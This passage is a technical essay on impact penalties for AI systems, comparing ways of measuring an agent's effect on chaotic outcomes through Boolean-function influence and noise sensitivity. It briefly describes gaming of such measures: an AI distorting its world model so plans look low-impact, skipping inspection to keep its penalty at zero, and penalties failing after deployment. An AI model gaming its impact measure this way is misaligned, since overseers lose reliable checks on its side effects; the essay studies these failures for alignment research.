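# When chaos hides an agent's influence on an outcome and when it does not

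## The question and the terms needed to state it

Some AI safety researchers propose subtracting an impact penalty from an AI system's objective, so that the system scores worse the more it changes the world. They hope such a system would do its job without large side effects, even if nobody had listed those effects in advance. But the weather and many other systems are chaotic, meaning that they amplify small disturbances. Almost anything an AI does will therefore alter the distant future a great deal, so a usable penalty has to leave out some of those changes.

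In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The AI gives him apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the choice of breakfast should not count as a high-impact action even though it decided the election, and most people would probably agree.

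It is less obvious why. Armstrong and Levinstein's reason, that all sorts of minor effects could swing an election this close, can't be the whole explanation. If the AI had bribed the voter, the election would have been just as close and just as exposed to other minor effects, but it seems a penalty should apply to a bribe. The difference seems to be that the AI could predict which way the bribe would push the vote. Armstrong and Levinstein reach a similar view, since they go on to look for changes that someone could predict beforehand.

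The question is when an agent can foresee its effect on something like an election, and when it has a real effect whose direction nobody could have predicted. Mathematicians who study functions of many yes-or-no inputs have precise tools for this, though they built them for voting rules, computer science and statistical physics. Hardly anyone has applied those tools to impact penalties, so this report derives several of the links between the two subjects from material in the sources.

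### Sensitive dependence and coarse outcomes

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two almost identical starting states lead to very different histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the strong form that people usually have in mind. For almost every starting state, and almost every second state close to it, the gap between the two histories grows roughly as

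gap at time t ≈ (gap at time 0) × e^(λt), with λ > 0.

The growth stops once the gap is as large as the system allows. In *Predictability* (1972), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in the larger features of the weather double about every three days. At that rate a disturbance grows about a thousandfold in a month.

None of this requires chance, because the equations of a chaotic system fix a single future for each exact state. The main lesson of the lecture on Lorenz in *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) is that determinism and predictability are different. The system appears random when an observer knows its state only roughly. From here on, "random" always refers to this ignorance of details.

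Lorenz's 1972 talk gave the butterfly effect its name, somewhat by accident. The convener of the session, Philip Merilees, supplied the title, which asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas; Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. Lorenz began the talk with two propositions. If one flap of a butterfly's wings can produce a tornado, so can every other flap, and so can everything that larger creatures do. And if a flap can produce a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes alone and at most change the order in which weather events occur. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) remarks that people often forget this part. For impact penalties it is the more useful part, because it separates the size of an effect from its direction. (Lorenz did not claim to have settled the question in the title.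 He thought the evidence for an unstable atmosphere overwhelming, but short of proof.)

Physicists now use "butterfly effect" for several phenomena. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) distinguishes ordinary sensitive dependence, a more severe unpredictability in turbulent fluids, and the literal flapping of a real butterfly. Here the term refers only to a large difference in outcome that a small action causes through chaotic amplification, in a direction nobody foresaw.

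"Outcome" also needs a definition, because if it means the position of every particle, every action changes it. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that firing a single neuron has some tiny influence on atoms across the galaxy. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by grouping detailed worlds into cells. They pick many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all of these variables agree. A coarse outcome generalizes this idea. It is a function f of the detailed state of the world that keeps only a few facts. In most of what follows, it keeps only the answer to one yes-or-no question, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

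Describing outcomes coarsely rules out cases where the only difference is that the president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would have been. It doesn't rule out the breakfast example, because who won the election is already a very coarse fact, and the apricots changed it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise the same difficulty about the weather in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They point out that describing the world in broader features doesn't change the underlying dynamics, and a small perturbation can still change the broad features.

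### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR.

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, such as filtering spam or curing someone's cancer, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a number that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. u is meant to have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, and R is meant to have no limit. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger task score.

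Measuring a change requires a comparison world, called the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make this a real possibility with its own probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through something noisy, like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. In most later proposals, the AI exists and the baseline is what would have happened if it had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues describe two versions, in which the AI either does nothing from the beginning or behaves as it actually did up to the previous step and does nothing from there.

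The choice of baseline matters even without chaos. Lindner and colleagues discuss an AI whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the AI had never done anything, the vase would have broken. An AI compared with that baseline therefore has a reason to save the vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Restarting the comparison at every step removes this incentive, but also removes some desirable incentives to clean up.

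Now add chaos. Suppose R measures how far the actual world ends up from the baseline. Given enough time, every disturbance of the atmosphere leads to a world about equally far away. What goes wrong then depends on the baseline:

- If the baseline is a world where nobody switched the AI on, then even an idle AI has disturbed the air by running. Every option, idleness included, carries about the same penalty. Subtracting the same number from every option changes no decision, so the AI acts as if it had no penalty, which is a failure that Arbital warns about.
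- If the baseline is an idle AI, then idleness scores zero and everything else scores close to the maximum. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent to do nothing at all. Its designers could lower μ until it starts to act, but by then the penalty may be too weak to stop real side effects.

Either way, R no longer distinguishes the apricots from the bribe. Researchers have proposed specific penalties meant to do better, and judging them requires a way to describe the size of an effect and, separately, its direction.

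### A world made of bits

We describe the world at the moment of the action by n bits, x₁ to xₙ, each either +1 or −1, and treat them as independent fair coin flips. One of them, xᵢ, is the action, which is +1 for apricots and −1 for biscuits. The others stand for everything else that might matter, such as gusts of wind and the moods of voters. The coarse outcome is f(x), which is +1 if Alice wins and −1 if Bob does. The function f accounts for everything that happens between breakfast and the final count.

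This is the standard setting of a branch of mathematics called the analysis of Boolean functions, and the textbook by O'Donnell (2021) introduces much of it through elections. Its basic quantity is the discrete derivative, which will go by the name of realised effect here:

Dᵢf(x) = ½ [ f(x with xᵢ = +1) − f(x with xᵢ = −1) ].

This quantity is half the difference between the election outcome with apricots and the outcome with biscuits, with the rest of the world held fixed. It is 0 if the same candidate wins both times, +1 if Alice wins with apricots and Bob wins with biscuits, and −1 if it is the other way round.

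There are two natural ways to average this over all the states the world might be in. The influence of bit i is the probability that flipping it changes the outcome, whatever the direction. For a voter this is the chance of casting the swing vote, as Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, explains. The average effect is the mean of Dᵢf with its sign kept, so that changes in opposite directions cancel. Let p₊ be the probability that the realised effect is +1, and p₋ the probability that it is −1. Then

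influence = p₊ + p₋, and average effect = p₊ − p₋.

The average effect is therefore never larger in size than the influence, and the two are equal in size only if the action always pushes the same way when it changes the outcome. This always holds for monotone outcomes, a common class in which switching an input from −1 to +1 never lowers the outcome. An extra vote for Alice never makes her lose a normal election, so p₋ = 0 and the influence equals the average effect. O'Donnell proves this equality for monotone functions, and *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) gives an example without monotonicity (parity, below) where it fails.

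The average effect is also the change that the action makes to the probability of the outcome, which connects it to penalties. If Alice wins with probability a after apricots and b after biscuits, the mean of f is 2a − 1 in the first case and 2b − 1 in the second, and half the difference is a − b. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities of this kind for the world with the AI on and the world with it off. The identification with O'Donnell's derivative is derived in this report.

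Three model outcomes show how far apart the two averages can be. With a dictator, one bit decides: f = x₁. With majority, the more common value decides. With parity, f is the product of all the bits, so what counts is whether the number of −1s is even or odd. For three bits, the realised effect of the first bit depends on the other two like this:

| State of x₂ and x₃ | Dictator | Majority | Parity |
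|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Influence of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average effect of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Majority and parity treat all bits alike, so the last two rows also hold for x₂ and x₃. With a dictator, x₂ and x₃ never affect the outcome, so the influences are 1, 0 and 0, and the average effects are the same. In a majority of three, a voter affects the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. A vote always pushes the outcome towards the candidate it was cast for, so its effects don't cancel in the average.

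With parity, flipping any bit flips the outcome in every possible state of the world. But whether switching x₁ to +1 raises or lowers the outcome depends on the product of x₂ and x₃, which is positive half the time and negative half the time, so someone who knows only x₁ knows nothing about f. Parity is an exact case of Lorenz's two propositions, that every flap matters as much as every other and that each is as likely to prevent the tornado as to cause it (again, the comparison is derived here). Nobody thinks the atmosphere literally computes a parity, and how close real chaotic dynamics come to it is a separate question.

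An action can therefore stand in one of three relations to an outcome:

- The effect is large and has a known direction. The influence is large and the average effect is nearly as large. The dictator's bit is like this, and so is a reliable bribe in a tied election.
- The effect is large and has an unknown direction. The influence is large and the average effect is close to zero, as with any bit of a parity.
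- The effect is too rare to matter. Here the influence itself is small, so the average effect must be small too. O'Donnell gives the influence of one voter in a majority of n as roughly 0.8/√n for large n. That is about 8% for 101 voters and less than a tenth of a percent for a million. If the outcome requires unanimity the influence falls much faster, to 1 in 512 with only ten voters.

These are regions of a continuum, and the majority of three sits somewhere between the first and the last.

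The breakfast example combines two of them. Suppose the voter's vote is x₁ times m, where m = ±1 is a mood that nobody can observe. Apricots lead him to vote for Alice in one mood and for Bob in the other. Add two ordinary voters and let the majority decide. The breakfast makes a difference only when the other two disagree, so its influence is 1/2. Its realised effect in those cases is m, so its average effect is 0. With a million voters instead of three, the influence also becomes tiny. Given that everyone else has tied, the influence rises to 1, but the average effect is still 0. So a closer election makes the breakfast more likely to matter, but nobody can predict which candidate it will help without knowing the voter's mood.

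If the AI observes m before it cooks, it knows what each breakfast would do in a tie, and serving apricots becomes much more like offering a bribe, though nothing else about the election has changed. Influence and average effect don't reflect this change, because both average over everything the AI might have known. The foreseeable effect does, because it is the realised effect as predicted from what the agent knows about the rest of the world.

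### What the model leaves out

Treating the bits as independent fair coins is a strong assumption. O'Donnell calls it "somewhat unrealistic" for voters but defends it as a good basis for comparing voting rules when one has no other information. O'Donnell also suggests that the bits could represent only the undecided voters. It helps here to read them similarly, as the details that remain uncertain after everything predictable has gone into f. Even then, the uncertain details of the real world are correlated, because neighbouring parcels of air move together and voters in one town read the same news.

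Assuming that the bits are independent also hides the difference between evidence and causation. Armstrong and Levinstein define impact through conditional probabilities, but they note that one might prefer a causal comparison, which counts only what the AI brings about and leaves out anything its being on is merely evidence for. The two agree when the bits are independent, because learning the value of xᵢ then gives no information about the other bits, but they can differ when the bits are correlated.

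The model can treat the AI's own choice as a coin toss because the realised effect doesn't depend on the value of xᵢ. But the choice must be independent of the rest of the world. An AI that reads the voter's mood and always serves the breakfast that favours Alice breaks this assumption. Alice then gets the vote every time, even though the average effect of apricots over all moods is still zero. An AI that uses chaos on purpose breaks the assumption in the same way.

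A single yes-or-no outcome doesn't capture magnitude. The answer to "did anyone die?" is the same for one death and for a million. A single outcome is also a weak safeguard, because a capable AI could keep one fact as it would have been and change everything around it. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions or even billions of variables for this reason. A single outcome is still the right place to start, because with a longer list we would have to determine, for each fact, whether an effect on it has a foreseeable direction.

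## Two ways to measure an agent's impact when effects are chaotic

Suppose an AI's impact penalty depends on whether Alice wins the election. The AI can turn what it knows about the election into a single number in two natural ways. It can compare forecasts, by estimating Alice's chance of winning if it acts and if it doesn't, then subtracting one from the other. Or it can forecast the difference, by estimating how much the world with its action will differ from the world without it. When effects are chaotic, these methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same action.

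### Armstrong's hurricane

Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2012, in a proposal that preceded his paper with Levinstein. In the proposal, a master AI writes the program for a second AI, which will make up to a thousand paperclips in an open factory. A chance event might erase the program before it arrives. The master AI compares the futures in which the program arrives with those in which it doesn't, and receives a penalty if some coarse description of the world is much more likely in one case than in the other.

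Armstrong specified that the AI should estimate each probability separately, then take the size of the difference. Estimating the difference directly causes problems when effects are chaotic. Suppose the AI suspects that its program will change where a hurricane strikes, but has no idea where it would strike with or without the program. It still knows that the two outcomes differ by a hurricane, so its estimate of the difference is large.

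Suppose a hurricane will hit one of twenty equally likely coasts, and running the program amounts to picking the coast again at random. Each coast faces a 5% risk with or without the program, so comparing the two forecasts gives a difference of zero for every coast. But the program changes which coast is hit 95% of the time, so an AI that forecasts the difference between the two outcomes will conclude that it has a huge impact.

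Comparing forecasts still requires coarse outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a complete description of the world includes whether the AI is on, so any such description has probability zero in either the forecast with the AI on or the one with it off. The two forecasts would then always differ as much as possible.

Both methods appear in later work, usually without comment. Armstrong and Levinstein's main formula subtracts probabilities, as Armstrong had recommended. Arbital considers a penalty that forecasts the difference: it is proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that a measure of impact should count only what the AI can predict. In their example, lifting a finger can affect the weather and so delay a conception by seconds, with the result that a different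 person is born. But to illustrate how to compare the features of two worlds, they use the expected size of the difference. If the features include anything about who is born, that formula can assign a large impact to lifting a finger.

### The two measures in the bit model

The following link between Armstrong's two readings and the mathematics of Boolean functions is derived here. As before, Alice wins with probability a after apricots and b after biscuits, and the realised effect of apricots is +1 with probability p₊ and −1 with probability p₋. Then

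comparing forecasts gives |a − b| = |p₊ − p₋|, the size of the average effect;

forecasting the difference gives p₊ + p₋, the influence.

The second number exceeds the first by twice the smaller of p₊ and p₋. So comparing forecasts gives a lower score only to the extent that the action sometimes pushes the outcome one way and sometimes the other.

If the outcome is monotone, p₋ is zero and the two measures agree. (*Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection--union problem* (2026) uses the same equality in a problem about families of sets.) With parity, p₊ and p₋ are both one half, so comparing forecasts gives 0 and forecasting the difference gives 1, the largest possible gap. So a penalty can miss a large butterfly effect only if the outcome isn't monotone. If an action can only help Alice, and often does, both methods will penalize the AI for it.

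There is another way to see why the measures come apart. Any outcome of this kind can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of the bits, each with its own coefficient. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The average effect of a bit is the coefficient of the term that contains only that bit. Its influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it, a standard formula that *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) also uses. For x₁ in the majority, the average effect is ½ and the influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The two are equal, and a proposition in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that this holds for every monotone function. The parity of three bits has a single term, x₁x₂x₃, with coefficient 1. No bit appears alone, so every average effect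 is 0, but every influence is 1. Comparing forecasts therefore measures only what an action does by itself, while forecasting the difference also includes what it does in combination with details that nobody knows.

This limits the total impact that comparing forecasts can measure. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), majority has the largest possible sum of single-bit coefficients, about 0.8√n for n bits. Swapping the labels +1 and −1 on a bit reverses the sign of its coefficient, so the sizes of the average effects can't add up to more than this either, whatever the outcome. With a million bits, the total is at most about 800, and the typical bit has an average effect below a thousandth. Influence has no comparable limit, since each of a million bits can have an influence of 1. An AI that compares forecasts will therefore find that most small details of the world hardly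 matter to any given outcome, even when changing any one of them would reverse it.

### What each method needs to know

Predicting how an action will change an outcome takes more knowledge than comparing a forecast with the action to a forecast without it. Suppose an AI simulates one future with its action and one without, picking the unknown details at random each time. A fifty-fifty outcome will differ between the two futures half the time, even if the action does nothing. To measure the action's influence, the AI has to use the same details in both simulations and change only the action, so it needs a model of how the outcome comes about.

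Records of what happened after each action don't provide such a model. Statisticians have the same difficulty when they ask whether an exposure caused a disease or whether a defendant caused an injury. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) considers the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment and would not occur without it. For Alice's victory and the apricots, this probability is p₊. Frequencies alone set bounds on p₊ but don't determine it, even when nothing confounds the comparison.

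The same reasoning shows that the influence on the election can lie anywhere between |a − b| and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. If Alice wins half the time after each breakfast, that range runs from 0 to 1. The breakfast might be irrelevant, or it might reverse the result every time, and randomized trials that record only breakfasts and winners cannot distinguish these cases, however many are run. If the outcome is known to be monotone, then p₋ = 0 and the influence is exactly |a − b|. Weaker knowledge can also help, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives tighter bounds from partial information about the causal structure.

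Comparing forecasts therefore has the practical advantage that people could check both forecasts against a track record, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an AI simulates pairs of worlds that differ only in its action, and the outcome behaves like a parity. The outcome differs within every pair, so the size of the difference is always 1. If the AI takes the size first and then averages over many pairs, it still gets 1, which is the influence. If it averages the signed differences first and then takes the size, the positive and negative differences cancel, but only gradually. The remainder is typically about 0.08 after 100 pairs and 0.008 after 10,000. So an AI that correctly averages first but runs too few simulations will still be penalized for butterfly effects because of its own sampling error.

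### When every action scores the maximum

Forecasting the difference can leave an AI with no effective penalty, a problem Arbital calls permissiveness inside chaotic systems. If any small disturbance rearranges the atmosphere, an AI that deliberately causes a hurricane changes the air's motion no more than one that makes breakfast, so its penalty is no higher. When every action carries the same maximum penalty, the penalty doesn't affect which action the AI chooses.

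A small calculation, again derived here, shows when this happens. Suppose an outcome has probability p if the AI does nothing, and a butterfly effect redraws the outcome independently with the same probability. Other actions might make the outcome certain or impossible. The table gives the scores for an outcome with probability one half and for a rare one.

| What the action does | Comparing forecasts, p = 50% | Forecasting the difference, p = 50% | Comparing forecasts, p = 5% | Forecasting the difference, p = 5% |
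|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draws the outcome again | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Makes the outcome certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rules the outcome out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For a fifty-fifty outcome, forecasting the difference gives the same score to an action that randomly redraws the outcome through a butterfly effect as to one that fully controls it in either direction. If even making breakfast redraws the outcome, the AI doesn't raise its score by choosing the result instead. Flipping one bit of a parity would score 1, because it reverses the outcome every time rather than redrawing it.

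The rare outcome looks more encouraging at first, because causing the hurricane carries ten times the penalty of a butterfly effect that accidentally re-randomizes whether it happens. But preventing the hurricane carries only about half the penalty of the butterfly effect. An AI that has to act somehow would then get a lower penalty by taking control of the weather than by leaving it to chance. Arbital lists a weather-control system among the strange things a low-impact AI might build, though there its purpose is to stop the AI's later actions from disturbing the weather again.

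A penalty can also reach its maximum without any chaos, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They trained agents in small grid worlds, and one of their penalties measured how hard it would be to return to a baseline state. It took its maximum value of 1 whenever returning was impossible. In one grid world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The short route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Neither push could be fully undone, so both scored 1, and the agent took the short route. It did so with all three baselines tested, even with the best of eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 chosen for each.

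A second grid world contained a conveyor belt that carried sushi to a hungry person. The belt moved on its own, so the agent could never return to the starting state, and a penalty that used that state as its baseline was always 1. The agent behaved as if it had no penalty, but it still passed the test because an agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone. A test therefore needs to include a harmful shortcut, because otherwise an agent can pass whether its penalty works or is stuck at its maximum.

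Krakovna and colleagues fixed the box problem with a graded measure of how many states the agent has made harder to reach. Pushing the box into the corner closes off more states than pushing it aside, so the agent learned to take the longer route. However, a graded measure helps only if harmless actions score lower than harmful ones. The distance of air molecules from their baseline positions is also a graded measure, but after enough time it gives every action about the same score.

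Arbital adds that the failure might appear late. An AI in training may have a simple model of the world, in which each action affects only a few things. Its actions then get different penalties, and it learns to avoid the heavily penalized ones. As its model improves, it discovers that everything it does affects everything in its future. All penalties rise to the maximum, so a penalty that worked in testing would fail after deployment, possibly when the AI has become too capable for anyone to switch off.

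Lindner and colleagues describe the same development for an AI that can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The better it predicts the detailed consequences of its actions, the stronger its reason to stay idle. They advise against solving this by limiting the AI's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid real side effects. They also observe that sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem for the scheme, since an AI can do most tasks without them. But it can do little without moving, which disturbs the air.

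### Counting only predictable changes

Armstrong and Levinstein would count only changes that someone could predict beforehand. They point out that if an AI can't predict an outcome well, because the outcome is chaotic or because of physical limits on information, its two forecasts will tend to be close together. They hope this will separate the small effects an AI has by accident from the large ones it has on purpose. Comparing forecasts does this automatically, as long as the AI doesn't know which way its actions will change the outcome.

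One of their own measures undoes it, though. The idea is that in a low-impact world, learning whether the AI was on should make little difference to the expected value of many different utility functions. To make this strict, Armstrong and Levinstein also let the comparison assume any set of facts from a large collection, and take the largest difference they can find. In the breakfast example, the facts might include the voter's mood and a tie among everyone else. Given those facts, the choice between apricots and biscuits decides the election. The measure subtracts forecasts in the right order, but by searching for the most revealing assumptions it brings the butterfly effect back. It would even give the maximum score to an ordinary vote among a million, by assuming that the others have tied. (Both consequences are derived here from the formula.)

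Arbital objects to the whole approach because counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse what the AI knows with what happens. For example, releasing a poison into the environment might count as acceptable as long as nobody knows who will get hurt.

I think the objection is right, but the poison is not the best example for it. Suppose the poison will kill ten people in a town of ten thousand. Each resident's risk of death rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a penalty calculated separately for each resident might miss. But the AI can foresee about ten more deaths, because poison predictably increases the number of deaths. The forecast death tolls with and without the poison therefore differ by a large amount.

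An unlabelled lever at a dam is a clearer example. Pulling it either floods the valley or prevents a flood, depending on a setting that the AI hasn't checked, and the two are equally likely. In the bit model, the outcome is the parity of two bits, the lever and the setting. The risk of a flood is 50% whether or not the AI pulls the lever, so comparing forecasts gives an impact of zero. No chaos is involved, and a minute's inspection would reveal the setting, but comparing forecasts doesn't distinguish ignorance that the AI could easily remove from ignorance that nobody could. If the task requires pulling the lever, inspecting the setting first would raise the AI's penalty from zero to 1, because the AI would then know that one choice makes a flood certain and the other rules it out.

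Naiff and Goel describe a more active version of this problem. Because the AI computes its impact with its own world model, it has an incentive to change the model so that its plans appear to have little impact. They consider this incentive stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, since a distorted model would also free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on this problem in the context of low impact.

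The two methods also give different results as an AI learns more. The AI can forecast a large difference once it learns that the weather is chaotic, but its two forecasts will differ from each other only if it knows enough about the present weather to work out which way its effect will go, which is much harder.

### Impact as detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring impact by the traces an AI leaves behind. Suppose we have a partial description of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we can't determine from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact.

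Armstrong and Levinstein define impact using an imaginary ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The reasoner knows some background facts from before the AI's start signal. It assigns probabilities to later events, such as those fifty years on, once assuming the AI is on and once assuming it is off. The actual AI can't do these calculations, but it can estimate the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Its impact is low if the expected gap is zero.

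This measure combines the two orders of operations (the analysis is derived here). The ideal reasoner first averages over whatever the background facts leave open. The measure then takes the size of the gap, and the AI averages that size over what it can't compute. The measure therefore misses a butterfly effect when the necessary information is missing, but not when the calculation is merely difficult. If the background facts omit the voter's mood, the effects of the apricots cancel and the gap is zero. If the facts determine the mood in a way only the ideal reasoner could work out, the AI expects a gap, even though it doesn't know which candidate the apricots help.

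Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that an ideal reasoner with access to all later data might always detect the AI, so they proposed a second version in which the reasoner receives a random sample of that data. R is the smallest share of the data at which the sample's probabilities with the AI on and with it off have an expected ratio, in either direction, above ten. An AI that reorganizes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small share is enough. R therefore falls as impact rises, and a designer would have to reverse it, for instance by using 1/R, before putting it into U = u − μR. Otherwise the AI would gain utility by being easier to detect.

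Three invented cases show what chaos does to this measure. Each involves a million later records, and each record is a single bit.

- **Open traces.** Each record is +1 with probability 60% if the AI was on and 40% if it was off, independently of the others. If the AI was on, each record multiplies the expected ratio by 7/6, so fifteen records are enough. R is 0.0015%.
- **Scrambled traces.** Each record looks like a fair coin flip, and only the product of all million reveals whether the AI was on. Then 999,999 records give no evidence at all, and R is 100%.
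- **Scrambled traces and a complete past.** The ideal reasoner knows the exact state of the world before the start signal, and the world is deterministic. It can compute both futures, which chaos has made different in about half of all records. A single record has an even chance of settling the question, so the expected ratio is infinite from the start and R is one in a million.

Chaos hides the AI's influence from a reasoner that lacks a few details about the past, but makes it visible to one that knows them all. For a reasoner with complete knowledge, the measure reaches its maximum for every action, so making breakfast scores as badly as a takeover.

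The expected ratio has another problem, even without chaos. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the data will include a record a hundred million times more probable with the AI on than with it off. That alone raises the expected ratio to about 100, well past the threshold, even though the data would almost certainly reveal nothing about whether the AI was on. Arbital warns against impact penalties containing a fraction whose denominator can approach zero, because an agent might devote all its effort to remote possibilities of enormous penalties. Here R stays between 0 and 1, but a remote possibility can still determine its value. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would greatly reduce the problem, because a one-in-a-million event would add almost nothing to the average.

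## Which outcomes lose track of small changes: influence and noise sensitivity

Few outcomes are as fragile as the scrambled traces, from which we can learn nothing if a single record is missing. For example, a list of voters' intentions still usually gives the right winner when one entry in a hundred is wrong.

Like that list, an AI's knowledge of the world often covers most of the details but gets some of them wrong. An AI can predict some outcomes from such a record almost as well as from a complete and correct one, but for other outcomes the record is useless. A fairly simple test, based on the influence of each bit, often shows which kind an outcome is.

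### Splitting an outcome into parities

The test relies on the sum of products from the previous section, which mathematicians call the Fourier–Walsh expansion. Each term is the parity of some set S of bits, multiplied by a coefficient:

f(x) = Σ c_S × (product of the bits in S).

The coefficient c_S is the average of f times that product, so it measures how closely the outcome correlates with that parity. The degree of a term is the number of bits in S. The term is useful only to someone who knows something about all of these bits, because someone who knows nine bits of a degree-ten product and has no idea about the tenth knows nothing about the product.

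Because f is always +1 or −1, its squared coefficients sum to 1. Let W_k, the weight at degree k, be the sum of the squared coefficients of that degree. A dictator has all its weight at degree 1, and a parity of n bits has all of it at degree n. The majority of three has ¾ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3. For a majority of many bits, a formula that Garban and Steif quote gives about 64% at degree 1, 11% at degree 3, 5% at degree 5 and none at even degrees.

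### What errors do to each term

Suppose an agent has a copy y of the world's bits x, and each bit of the copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. If yᵢ is +1, xᵢ is +1 with probability 1 − ε and −1 with probability ε, so its expected value is 1 − 2ε, the correlation ρ. For either value of yᵢ, the best estimate of xᵢ is ρyᵢ. Because the errors are independent, the best estimate of a product of k bits is the product of their separate estimates, which is ρᵏ times the product of the copied bits.

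Noise therefore multiplies every degree-k term by ρᵏ. If 1% of the bits are wrong, ρ is 0.98. A degree-one term keeps 98% of its size, a degree-ten term 82%, a degree-100 term 13%, and a degree-500 term 0.004%.

Two formulas follow:

- The true outcome differs from the outcome computed from the copy with probability ½(1 − Σ ρᵏW_k), where the sum starts at k = 0.
- The agent's best forecast of f, given the copy, varies around the average of f with mean square Σ ρ²ᵏW_k, where the sum starts at k = 1. If this is close to zero, the copy is no help.

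*Noise sensitivity of boolean functions and applications to percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 1999) defined the two extremes for a family of outcomes, usually one for each number of bits n. The family is noise sensitive if, for every error rate between 0 and ½, the forecast from the copy approaches the base rate for nearly all copies as n grows. It is noise stable if the probability that errors change the outcome goes to zero with the error rate, at a speed that doesn't depend on n.

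A family is noise sensitive exactly when W₁ + … + W_k tends to 0 for every fixed k, so that all the weight moves to ever higher degrees. It is stable when the weight above degree k tends to 0 as k grows, uniformly over the family. The condition for sensitivity does not depend on the error rate, so a family that is sensitive at one error rate is sensitive at all of them.

Many outcomes are neither noise stable nor noise sensitive. *Oded Schramm's Contributions to Noise Sensitivity* (Garban, 2011) describes outcomes that split into a stable part and a sensitive part. A noisy copy of the input preserves the information about the stable part but loses the information about the sensitive part.

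### The squared-influence test

Computing all the weights is impractical for most outcomes, since n bits have 2ⁿ possible products. The main theorem of Benjamini and colleagues uses only the n influences. If the sum of their squares tends to 0 as n grows, the family is noise sensitive. For monotone outcomes the converse also holds, so the family is not noise sensitive if the sum stays above some positive number.

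The converse is easier to prove. In a monotone outcome, each bit's influence equals the coefficient of its own term, so the sum of squared influences is W₁. Noise shrinks degree-one terms only by the factor ρ, so if W₁ doesn't vanish, the noisy copy always keeps some information about the original outcome.

The other half is more surprising, because for a monotone outcome, small squared influences directly imply only that W₁ is small, yet W₂, W₃ and the rest turn out to be small too. Garban and Steif compare the reason to the uncertainty principle in physics. If a bit has a small influence, its realised effect is zero in nearly every state of the world. A function that is zero nearly everywhere can't consist mainly of low-degree terms, much as a short click can't consist mainly of low notes.

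The precise version of this idea is an inequality with the forbidding name of hypercontractivity. Suppose the realised effect is nonzero with probability I, so that its mean square is also I. If an agent has to estimate it from a copy with correlation ρ, the mean square of the estimate is at most

I^(2/(1 + ρ²)).

If I = 0.0001 and ρ = ½, the mean square falls by a factor of at least 250. Terms of degree two or less shrink by a factor of at most 16, so they account for at most about 6% of the original mean square. Summing this bound over all the bits shows that the low-degree weight of f itself tends to zero, at least if the sum of squared influences shrinks like a power of 1/n. The general case needs finer estimates, which Benjamini and colleagues adapted from work by Michel Talagrand.

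Those estimates cover only monotone outcomes. Benjamini and colleagues extend them to other outcomes with a procedure they call shifting. They choose a bit and compare every pair of worlds that differ only in that bit. Whenever the outcome is −1 with the bit at +1, and +1 with the bit at −1, they swap the outcome's two values. Doing this for each bit in turn makes the outcome monotone. Shifting never raises any bit's influence or reduces what a noisy copy reveals about the outcome.

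Shifting can change a function drastically, and the first step already turns parity into a dictator (derived here). Before that step, setting x₁ = +1 could make the outcome +1 or −1, and only someone who knew every other bit could tell which. Afterwards, it always makes the outcome +1. So if an action's effects all start to go in the same direction, the outcome can become much more predictable, and it never becomes less predictable.

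Benjamini and colleagues also point out a paradox about monotone outcomes that treat all n bits alike. The more likely a single flip is to change such an outcome, the less a little noise in all the bits affects it.

Influence measures two things here, which resolves the paradox. Since a flip can change the outcome in only one direction, the influence is also how much information the bit alone gives about the outcome. When the influence is large, every bit is a useful clue, and with many useful clues, mistakes in a few do little harm.

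### Worked examples

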